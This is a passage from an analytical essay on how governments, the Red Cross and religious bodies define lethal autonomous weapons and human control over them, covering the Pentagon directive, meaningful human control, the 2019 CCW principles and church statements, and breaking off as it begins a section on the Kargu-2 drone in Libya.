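Governments that took these arguments seriously had to decide which weapons the arguments applied to. Sparrow worried about a machine that learns and acts on reasons of its own, while Heyns objected to any device that decides which people die. A rule written for Sparrow's machine would not cover the Harpy, but one written to meet Heyns's objection could cover fairly simple weapons. Between 2012 and 2018, the United States, the Red Cross, Britain and China each put forward a definition, and these differ even in how they classify weapons that armed forces already own. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums still have no agreed definition.

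### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator.

"Once activated" means that a person always starts the process, so a weapon does not have to activate itself to meet the definition. It must, however, both select and engage targets. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has chosen only engages, so the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. The definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human".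 This changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The boundary with semi-autonomous weapons is harder to find. These weapons may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon's examples of a group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets. A broader definition of a group would allow a weapon to do more of the searching by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

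The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bans no weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces receive it. A weapon needs fresh approval if engineers substantially change its algorithms or if commanders want to use it against different targets or in different surroundings. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they select objects as targets. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated this limit more bluntly, barring such weapons from selecting humans as targets. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

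All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. Officials sometimes describe this rule as stricter than it is. In mid-2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Horowitz has also written that there is no requirement for a human in the loop.

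The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and told it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have become public. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had already "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. A Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates appropriate levels of human judgment. This would turn the Pentagon's phrase into law, but NOTUS observes that the bill does not define it.

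### The Red Cross, Britain and China

In 2016 the Red Cross published its working definition, which covers any weapon with autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The definition does not mention intelligence or learning, and it covers roughly the same machines as the American one. Read literally, it may even include landmines. The Red Cross wanted a broad definition because it thought states could learn which limits make a weapon acceptable by studying the autonomous weapons they already used.

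Britain defined autonomy much more strictly. In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would use its orders and surroundings to work out what to do, and would choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its general behaviour would be predictable, though individual actions might not be. The ministry classed a machine as merely automated if it followed fixed rules in response to its sensors, however little a person had to do with its operation.

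Suppose a commander wants to keep a bridge open until evening so that refugees can cross. An automated weapon could destroy any vehicle of a certain type that came within two kilometres. A system that was autonomous in the British sense would have to understand the purpose of the order. It would let a captured enemy truck carrying refugees pass, even though nobody had given it a rule about captured trucks. No weapon could do this in 2017, and the ministry doubted that one ever would. Its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons therefore ruled out very little. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it, but they declined.

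China's paper for the Geneva meeting of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human being intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
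- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, and the paper allowed for others. A device that kills regardless of the target breaks the rule of distinction, so a ban on weapons of this description would forbid something already illegal. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop and that kept acquiring new abilities. At the same meeting, China said it favoured a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them.

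### The definitions applied to three systems

The Phalanx, the Harpy and target-listing software show how far apart the definitions are.

| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Software that lists human targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Autonomous, under an operator's supervision | Autonomous, on the usual reading | Not autonomous, because an officer selects the target |
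| Red Cross, 2016 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous, because a person decides on the attack |
| Britain, 2017 | Automated, because it follows fixed rules | Automated, because it compares signals with a library | Not autonomous, because it does not understand a commander's intent |
| China, 2018 | Outside, because the operator can switch it off and it does not learn | Outside, because it attacks only listed signals and does not learn | Outside, because an officer can reject each name |

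The Harpy comes closest to matching China's list. It can kill, nobody controls it after launch, and its crew may be unable to call it back. But it attacks only signals in its library, which does not grow during the flight. Just Security considers the Harpy of the early 1990s "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. There is doubt because a planner could claim to have selected a target group made up of all the hostile radars in a valley. That would be a very loose use of the term, because the planner may not know whether the valley contains any radars.

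A ban that used the British or Chinese definition would cover none of the three systems. In 2018 it would probably have covered no weapon in the world, so a state could have voted for it without giving anything up. If a ban used the American or Red Cross definition without exceptions, navies would have to give up the Phalanx, a defensive gun that few people find objectionable. The Royal Navy carries the Phalanx too, which gave Britain a practical reason to prefer a narrow definition.

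There is also a respectable argument for narrow definitions. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only when a machine's choices no longer reflect the decisions of its makers and users, and the British and Chinese definitions describe something like that machine. But they exclude simpler weapons that can be dangerous because they understand so little. A munition might dive onto an antenna, for example, because it cannot detect the children beside it. The British definition would count a weapon as autonomous only if it understood its orders well enough to avoid some of these mistakes.

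States can avoid the choice by using a broad definition to settle which weapons they have to discuss, and separate rules to ban some of these and restrict the others. The American directive is somewhat similar, since it covers many weapons but requires senior officials to approve only some of them. The Red Cross's 2021 treaty proposal combines a broad definition with separate bans and restrictions.

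None of the four definitions covers target-listing software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June 2026 memorandum, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover the program that finds and ranks targets, even if a person fires the missile, but it would also make the definition very broad, because most modern air strikes use some kind of planning software. A rule about what the officer must know and do before approving a name on the target list would address the danger more directly.

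### Meaningful human control

Rules based on human control specify what a person must do and leave the type of machine open. In April 2013 the British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, published a paper on British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what this promise required. It called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Within a year or so, diplomats in Geneva were using the phrase.

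Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the American scholar Heather Roff set out the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in 2016. They began with two arrangements that they expected almost everyone to reject: a machine using force with no human control, and a person pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it, without any idea of what is happening. The person in the second case has some control, since nothing happens until they press the button. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control this limited, and Moyes and Roff expected states to negotiate what else it should require.

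Moyes proposed four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the way the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
3. A person makes a timely judgement and can intervene in time.
4. Someone is accountable for what happens.

An officer who has one minute for each of sixty names probably lacks the information and certainly lacks the time. The Phalanx operator knows the system well and can switch it off, but has only seconds to do so. The people who plan a Harpy mission may have excellent information on the day of the launch, but they cannot intervene later.

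Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, offered a different definition in 2015. They drew three requirements from how people control the weapons that armies already use. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. And engineers must have tested the weapon and trained its users properly. Horowitz and Scharre did not require that operators be able to intervene after launch. The planner who has studied the valley for two days could therefore exercise meaningful human control over a Harpy under their definition, but hardly under Moyes's.

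The roboticist Noel Sharkey approached the problem through psychology. He distinguished five arrangements, according to what the human being does:

- A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
- A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
- A program selects one target, and a person has to approve it.
- A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
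- A program selects a target and attacks it without any human involvement.

He accepted deliberation by a person, and also choosing from a list if the person had time to think about each target. He rejected having a person approve a single target the computer proposed, even though a human is then in the loop, because automation bias leads people to trust the computer's answer too readily and to look for evidence that supports it. Whether target-listing software passes this test depends on details of how officers use it, such as whether they compare several candidates or confirm one name at a time. The Phalanx in automatic mode gives its operator limited time to veto an attack, and a Harpy in flight needs no operator.

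Sharkey's ranking assumes that people think better when they have to find the answer themselves. This is plausible for an officer with an hour to decide, but less so for a Phalanx operator facing several missiles at once.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more exactly. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if their behaviour comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from a single person to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions.

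The first, **tracking**, requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. One can test for this by changing the facts. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, so its behaviour tracks that fact, but it still dives if a school bus parks beside the radar. The bus would give any decent planner a reason to call off the attack, and the munition cannot respond to that reason. It therefore fails the condition wherever buses are likely to appear. It might pass on the open sea, against a warship's radar with no civilian vessels nearby.

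**Tracing** requires that people can follow the outcome back to at least someone who helped design or use the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what its effects may be, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Similarly, a drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash is still to blame for deciding earlier to drink and drive. With target-listing software, the officer who approves a name may not know how the program chose it, and the engineer who does know may never have learned how little time the officers would have. Several people have then contributed to the strike, but none fully meets the condition.

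On this view, Sparrow's responsibility gap is a fault that armies can correct. If nobody in the chain has the required understanding, the army has to train someone, simplify the system or not use it. The two conditions also show why being close to the attack is not enough, since a distant planner may meet them when the officer who launches the weapon does not.

They are much less useful as the text of a treaty. Applying them requires agreement on which moral reasons are relevant, and states disagree about that when they argue over proportionality. Responsiveness also comes in degrees, and the account does not set a minimum. An inspector could check whether an army limits a patrol to one hour, but would have great trouble checking whether a weapon tracks its users' reasons.

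### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

American diplomats declined to adopt "meaningful human control" and kept to the wording of the directive. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described that wording as deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment changes with a weapon's surroundings. Sailors using a gun to defend a ship against missiles have no time to decide about each one, while people planning a strike on a building may have days.

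A second American argument is that control matters less than whether a weapon carries out the intention of the people who use it. An American paper for the expert group in 2018 described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises almost no judgment, because he approves by reflex each strike the computer recommends. Less control can also serve the user's intention better. A gunner has more control over the aim of an unguided bomb than over a missile that corrects its own course, but the missile is more likely to hit the intended target.

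These points are sound, but they weaken the case for "meaningful human control" less than they seem to. Moyes and Roff had used the example of someone who presses a button without thinking to explain why they added "meaningful". Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that "control" is the better word because it includes the power to act on a judgement. For example, an officer may conclude that an attack has become wrong but have no means of stopping it.

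Another weakness of the American standard is that it sets no minimum for human judgment or care. It requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders *can* exercise appropriate judgment, and lets the commanders' own government decide what is appropriate. A separate paragraph tells those who use the weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. In principle, a commander could exercise judgment once, on the first day of a campaign, and the weapons could still be attacking a month later.

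The directive's detailed provisions, though, require a good deal of control. The weapon must finish its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. Operators must have clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Forces must be able to deactivate a weapon that uses AI if it behaves in ways they did not intend. The 2026 memorandum makes controllability a requirement for AI in national security, and defines it as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

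American allies have used both "judgment" and "control". The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, lists several of their phrases together. NATO's principles of October 2021 use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the Pentagon's. British policy has called for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". By 2026 the Geneva drafts used both words, referring to context-appropriate human judgement and control.

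### Control at the moment of attack and control in advance

Much of the disagreement over terms comes from different views of when people exercise control. They can control an attack while it happens, by approving or stopping it, or beforehand, by limiting what the weapon can do after they release it. A joint 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross described practical limits on the weapon and on where it operates, as well as practical ways for people to supervise it and intervene.

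Limiting the type of target reduces the number of judgements that someone has to make during an attack. Compassion is seldom called for when a munition can strike only incoming missiles, but it often is when a weapon targets armed men, who may be surrendering, wounded or farmers guarding their sheep.

The area and duration of a search matter because the facts can change while the munition is searching. Suppose one planner lets a munition search a square of ten kilometres by ten for half an hour, and another allows fifty kilometres by fifty for six hours. The first search covers 50 square-kilometre-hours and the second covers 15,000. If civilian radars that resemble military ones switch on at the same average rate everywhere, the second munition has 300 times as many chances to encounter one. The second planner can do little more than guess what the munition will find, while the first has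 a reasonable idea, even though the seeker and signal library are the same and no person intervenes in either case.

Limiting the number of attacks contains the damage from an unforeseen error. If a signal library has a mistake in it, one Harpy destroys one wrong target, but a battery that launches 54 may repeat the mistake 54 times before anyone has looked at the first result. A gun that reloads has no built-in limit, so someone must set one or be ready to switch the gun off.

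Commanders can also restrict access to the area where a weapon operates. For example, they can warn ships to stay out of a zone or put a fence around a base that an automatic gun defends. These measures make the weapon's simple criteria for identifying targets more accurate, since almost anything that still enters the area is likely to be hostile.

Control in advance still works when communications are jammed, and it suits weapons that have to react faster than a person can. But it cannot respond to unexpected events, such as a soldier surrendering or a bus arriving. Control at the moment of attack can, if the operator has enough time, a clear view of the scene and a working communications link. The two kinds of control can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, and the case for requiring both is strongest where civilians are close and the fighting is slow enough for an operator to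 check the target.

The most important part of Article 36's demand was human control over *individual attacks*. Under the law of war, commanders must assess each attack, but the law does not fix how large or long one attack may be. If a government could call a month of autonomous strikes across a province a single attack, one approval would satisfy almost any rule about human control. Limits on the area, duration and number of strikes prevent this. Such limits are also easier to specify than "meaningful" or "appropriate" control, although states would still have to agree on the figures or on a way to set them.

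### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The expert group avoided figures. It listed ten possible guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in August 2019. The parties to the CCW endorsed the list that November. The list is not legally binding, but it was the first text on autonomous weapons that they had all accepted.

Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and human beings remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control. They must review new weapons, assess and reduce risks during development, and consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology. They should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law. Policy should not treat the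 machines as if they were human, or hold back civilian uses of autonomous technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject.

The 2019 addition deals with the relation between people and weapons. The group reached agreement on it by using the term "human-machine interaction", to which no delegation strongly objected, instead of "meaningful human control" or "human judgment". This interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use complies with the law. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

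An engineer who writes the software, an officer who approves the mission and an operator who can stop the attack all interact with the machine. The principle does not specify which of them is indispensable or how much any of them has to know, and it sets no limit on targets, area, duration or the number of attacks. The full list of principles does not define a lethal autonomous weapons system, so governments could endorse it whether they used China's five characteristics or the Red Cross's critical functions. It also does not identify any weapon that states may not build. The United States could accept the principles and keep its directive, and Britain could accept them while maintaining that no autonomous weapon yet existed.

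## Churches and other faith bodies take up the question, 2013 to early 2024

The states that endorsed the 2019 guiding principles agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but they did not explain why. Religious bodies had been offering reasons since 2013. In early November of that year, the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, called for a ban at its assembly in Busan, South Korea. Less than a week later, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi raised the subject at the annual meeting of the CCW in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013). Tomasi represented the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See is a party to the treaty, so its diplomats can speak and submit papers like any state's, while other churches attend as campaigners.

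### Compassion in war

At the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Tomasi argued that even well-programmed machines that obeyed the law of war could not truly replace human beings in decisions over life and death, because such decisions call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He said that the "ethical governor", Arkin's proposed software for blocking unlawful attacks, would not be enough even if it worked, since no human being would take a meaningful part in the decision. The collection *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2017) contains his statement and the longer papers that followed.

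Tomasi said that studies of soldiers' experiences, which he did not name, show an innate aversion to killing that can lead soldiers to show mercy even in battle. Arkin had cited a survey in which soldiers admitted to serious misconduct. Both findings may be true, since the same soldier may spare one prisoner and beat another. In 2015 the Holy See's mission in Geneva replied that an officer with serious training in law and human values can do a great deal to restrain the cruelty of war. This is a good argument for training officers, but it does not show that they would kill fewer civilians than Arkin's machine.

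In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Diego Mauri points out that the law of war never requires anyone to spare a lawful target. He concludes that the argument from compassion is at best a moral one. The Holy See was in effect asking states, as Heyns had in 2013, to protect a soldier's opportunity to do more than the law requires.

Tomasi also gave more practical reasons. He argued that large states would build these weapons first and gain a temporary advantage, but that others would copy them, as had happened with every weapon "from crossbows to drones". He also argued that governments would find it easier to go to war if none of their own soldiers died. He wanted states to act early, as they had when they banned blinding lasers.

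The crossbow is an awkward example for a churchman, because moral objections to a new weapon can also serve the people whose position it threatens. Mauri recounts that the Second Lateran Council temporarily banned the crossbow in 1139, when a peasant with little training could use one to shoot down a knight, which chivalric society found intolerable.

### Practical wisdom

In April 2015 the mission submitted a paper on ethics that relied heavily on the idea of prudence. For Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, prudence means the ability to apply general knowledge to particular cases, which people acquire through experience. The argument has four steps:

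1. Legal and moral rules are general, so someone has to interpret them. That person must understand what the rule is for and which features of the situation matter.
2. Good interpretation sometimes means breaking the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit.
3. A program can only follow its rules, even if some of them tell it how to rewrite itself.
4. A machine can therefore imitate prudent judgement but cannot exercise it.

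Suppose soldiers may fire on any armed man who approaches their post at night. A man with a rifle on his back walks towards them, carrying a wounded child to the medics. A prudent soldier understands that the rule exists to protect the post and that this man is no threat to it. Engineers could program an autonomous weapon with an exception for men carrying children, but that exception would not cover an armed man who arrived the next night pushing a wounded neighbour in a cart.

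The third step has the same weakness as the argument that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser drew from McDowell. The mission doubted that anyone could specify which past situations a learning machine should remember as a guide to later ones. But systems trained without such a specification can now often work out the purpose of a loosely worded instruction.

Better machines would not refute the fourth step as easily. In this tradition prudence is a virtue, which requires caring about doing right, so a machine that always made the prudent choice would still lack that virtue. But the mission would then have to explain why it should matter to the man with the child whether virtue or an imitation of it had saved him.

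### Just war and intention

Catholic teaching allows war in some circumstances. In a 1965 passage that Mauri quotes, the Second Vatican Council accepted that governments may defend themselves once they have exhausted every peaceful means. The Holy See therefore had to show what was wrong with autonomous weapons in particular.

Its 2015 paper considers the decision to go to war, the conduct of the fighting and the peace that follows, the usual divisions of just war thinking. On the first two, it mostly repeats concerns that Heyns and Human Rights Watch had already raised. The third had received less attention. The mission doubted that a lasting peace could grow if the victor kept armed robots flying over a defeated country, because the people there would live under a permanent threat. It recalled the siren of the German Stuka dive-bomber and the sound of the V1 flying bomb, which terrified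 civilians in the Second World War. A robot overhead could do similar psychological harm even if its use complied with every rule on distinction and proportionality.

The mission also appealed to the rule of double effect, which Catholic moralists use for acts that have both good and bad results. For example, a commander may bomb a bridge to stop a column of tanks, even though a ferryman nearby will probably die, if she intends only to stop the tanks and the harm is proportionate. The mission argued that engineers cannot easily express intention in technical terms, so a machine could not apply the rule.

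Double effect has always concerned the intentions of the person who orders the attack, and a bomb has no intentions either. Autonomy matters because it makes that person's intention less specific. If the weapon selects a tank six hours later and forty kilometres away, the commander intended only to destroy some tank, and cannot have considered the ferryman. Double effect therefore gives a reason to limit how far and how long a weapon may search, but much less reason to ban one that searches a single small, empty area for ten minutes.

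### Why a machine cannot be a moral subject

Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, told the expert group in November 2017 that a machine is only a complex set of circuits and can never become "a truly morally responsible agent". He said that to a machine, a person is just one set of numbers among others. He opposed giving robots legal personality because it would blur the distinction between persons and things, on which the law depends. The Holy See's diplomats reasoned that only a person is the source of his or her own acts and can answer for them.

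Unlike Sparrow, who had concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, the Holy See's 2015 paper places final responsibility on the authority that released the weapon. It cites the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The danger is that this authority will deny responsibility and blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. Some commanders might even choose the weapons for that reason.

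This claim is more modest than Sparrow's and easier to defend, since it depends only on how officials and their lawyers tend to behave. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur who wrote the main essays in the 2017 collection, asks armies to keep traceable records of how they use robots and to strictly identify who is responsible. These measures are more ordinary than the remedy Sparrow's claim calls for, and they would deal with much of the problem without requiring armies to give up the weapons.

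The mission also worried that if machines fight faster than political leaders can think, and impress them enough, the leaders may leave the important decisions to the machines and no longer really govern.

### What the Holy See wanted to ban

The 2015 paper proposes a ban on weapons that combine the power to kill with a possible loss of effective human control. Autonomy alone is not the test, and a fairly simple automatic weapon would fall under the ban if it could escape control. A working paper of April 2016 describes what significant control would require:

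- **Supervision.** A person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- **Behaviour.** The users know everything the weapon might do.
- **Surroundings.** They know the boundaries of the area, the people and objects in it, and the events likely to happen there.

The Phalanx, when used on an empty sea, comes fairly close to meeting the conditions because its computer follows fixed rules and its operator can switch it off. The Harpy fails because its planners cannot reliably call it back and do not know everything in the valley. Mauri reads the first condition strictly, so supervision does not count if events move too fast for a person to react. His reading would also put the Phalanx in doubt, although he limits his analysis to attacks on people.

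This test is more precise than the word "meaningful", but few weapons could pass it. The 2015 paper demands "absolute human supervision" of lethal systems, but concedes that nobody can guarantee that complex software will never do something its user has forbidden. Taken literally, the demand would exclude many weapons to which the Holy See has raised no particular objection.

The 2016 paper adds that sophisticated weapons have not defeated terrorists who use crude methods and are ready to die. But this is an argument against expensive weapons in general, and it would not persuade a government that found autonomous weapons useful against another army's tanks.

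From 2018 the Holy See relied increasingly on the Martens clause, which it called a "crucial regulating compass" in August 2018. Mauri thinks the clause could give the Holy See's moral objection legal standing. In November 2018 Jurkovič recommended precaution and prevention as the only lasting options, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*. By December 2021 the Holy See was disappointed at how little the expert group had done towards negotiating a binding treaty (Zengarini 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*).

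### Pope Francis in 2020 and 2024

Francis took up his diplomats' case in a message to the UN General Assembly in September 2020. He warned that autonomous weapons could "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency", as quoted by the Catholic Review. Tomasi had used some of the same words in 2014. In November 2020 the pope's monthly prayer intention was about artificial intelligence.

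Francis also devoted his message for the World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2024, to artificial intelligence. The Holy See quoted it repeatedly at the UN. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) describes a speech to the expert group in March in which Archbishop Ettore Balestrero used the message's phrase "grave ethical concern". The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* quotes another passage, in which Francis writes that remote control has "led to a lessened perception of the devastation" that weapons cause and of the burden of responsibility for using them.

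That criticism applies to a drone pilot who approves every strike. For Francis, then, having a human in the loop was not enough if that human felt nothing about the strike's effects. The message asked for proper human oversight of weapons but did not explicitly call for a ban, which Francis did in his G7 address five months later.

### The World Council of Churches and the interfaith statements

The World Council of Churches' *Statement on the Way of Just Peace*, adopted in Busan in 2013, begins by confessing faith in God as the creator of all life and therefore acknowledging that every human being bears God's image. The assembly urged governments to support an early ban on drones and other robotic weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. Because the churches sought a "just peace" and wanted to "delegitimize the institution of war", they had no reason to ask whether a robot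 could fight a war justly.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Catholic movement Pax Christi International gathered signatures from a wider range of religions. PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists the signatories as of May 2015, including Desmond Tutu, the former Anglican archbishop of Cape Town; the Catholic patriarchs of Jerusalem and of the Chaldeans in Iraq; the Dutch rabbi Awraham Soetendorp; and a Theravada Buddhist monk living in Geneva. José Henríquez, Pax Christi's secretary general, told PAX that the issue was not what technology could do but "what we want to use technology for".

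Most of the *Interfaith Declaration* resembles Human Rights Watch's secular case against the weapons. The signatories argue that the weapons will confuse civilians with fighters, that nobody will answer for the deaths, and that leaders will go to war more readily. In the only religious sentence, they call robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and to "the sacredness of life". They define fully autonomous weapons as machines that select and engage targets without human intervention and state that none exist yet, although the Harpy, which meets that definition, had existed for about two decades.

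The World Council of Churches kept up the campaign in 2019, when its executive committee asked member churches to lobby their governments, according to its *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2021 it published a campaign guide in six languages. That February it also issued a new interfaith appeal with a Californian branch of Pax Christi and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that began in Japan. The appeal, *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity*, covers policing and border control as well as war, and warns that machine learning tends to reproduce existing biases against vulnerable people. It also takes up an idea from the Holy See's 2015 paper, which had cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens the conscience. The signatories believed that such encounters keep some humanity in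 war.

Levinas's idea explains why a soldier's presence might matter. But the comparison with artillery is a problem here too, since a distant gunner doesn't meet anyone face to face, and neither does the officer who approves names on a screen. If that encounter is what matters, a ban on autonomous weapons would restore little of it.

In May 2023 an interfaith group within the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2023) changed the demand to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and regulation of the rest. This two-tier approach is easier to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, at least when it fires only at missiles. Two pacifist fellowships endorsed the approach, although it would leave some autonomous weapons legal.

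Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen endorsing bodies as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim. Judging by their names, several are general peace groups or national branches of the campaign, and Soka Gakkai International is the only one well known as Buddhist. Neither the 2015 declaration nor the 2021 appeal bases its argument on Jewish or Islamic law, or on specifically Buddhist or Hindu teaching. The texts show that people of several religions could sign the same conclusion, but not how each religion would reach it from its own sources. A broader group of religious leaders signed the Rome Call, a pledge on the ethics of AI, in Hiroshima in July 2024.

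Lists of signatories are also relevant to the Martens clause, because they are some evidence, though fairly weak, of what the public conscience rejects. Tutu's signature carried moral authority, but it was not evidence of what ordinary Anglicans thought.

### Which premises need faith

The belief that God made human beings in his image gives every person, including enemy soldiers, a worth that does not depend on behavior. In 2015 Francis told military chaplains never to regard the other as "merely an enemy to destroy", because he too is a person created in God's image. An evangelical article, Christianity Today's *Google Employees Protest AI Weapons. Christians Might Too*, makes the same point about enemies. Asaro and Heyns defended a similar idea of dignity without mentioning God.

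Neither this belief nor the sanctity of life shows by itself that autonomous weapons are worse than other weapons. If life is sacred, killing with a rifle violates that sanctity too. Condemning autonomous weapons in particular requires a further premise, such as that a responsible person must make each grave decision, or that an enemy must have some chance of mercy. An atheist can accept either premise, or dispute it without attacking anyone's religion. Claims about arms races, concealed responsibility and unpredictable software do not depend on faith, though faith may affect how much weight a person gives them. Someone who holds that each life belongs to God is less likely to accept a machine that treats people as data, even if it lowers the average number of deaths.

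### The evangelical statement of 2019

American evangelicals started from the same belief about God's image and reached a different position on weapons. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released a statement of principles on AI with about 65 initial signatories. Each of its twelve articles has an affirmation and a denial. In the third, the signatories deny that people can or should hand over their moral responsibility to any AI. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes their reason, that "only humanity will be judged by God" for what people and their tools do.

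Article 10 deals with war. As ERLC summarises it, love of neighbour and just war principles should govern military AI, and "human agency or moral culpability" cannot be delegated to it. The article also accepts that AI may help protect non-combatants. It requires human oversight or review of lethal action but does not call for a ban.

The Holy See and the evangelicals agree that a machine is not a moral agent. The Holy See concludes that armies should not have weapons that can escape a responsible person's control. The evangelicals conclude that whoever uses the weapon is guilty of any wrong it does, which leaves an army free to use it if someone accepts that guilt. Their position is more consistent with the old maxim about acting through another, and it allows for the possibility that a machine might save lives. But it protects victims less, since guilt before God comes after the deed, and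 "oversight or review" could be satisfied by an inquiry a week after the strike. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith found the statement strong on theology but weaker on the practical problems of new technology, and Article 10 supports his assessment.

Some evangelicals wanted more than limits, and The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* argues for prohibition. Others doubted that the consciences of those in charge were a sufficient safeguard. After an American general suggested in 2023 that Judeo-Christian values would keep his country's military AI ethical, Christianity Today's *What will we do when AI goes to war?* replied that the United States had done "undeniable evil in war as a matter of official policy".

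## Use in war and the quality of human supervision, 2020 to 2026

Before 2021, philosophers and church leaders were mostly writing about machines that armies had rarely, if ever, used against people. In March 2021, investigators working for the UN Security Council described what may have been an early case, in Libya. Armed forces have since used AI much more widely in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but mainly to propose targets or to finish an attack that a person began. Human control in those wars depends largely on whether the people who approve attacks really check them.

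### Kargu-2 drones in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The American public broadcaster KPBS (2021) reports that it can operate autonomously or under manual control and supposedly uses machine learning and image processing against its targets. In 2020, forces allied with the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli broke out of the city and drove back the troops of General Khalifa Haftar.

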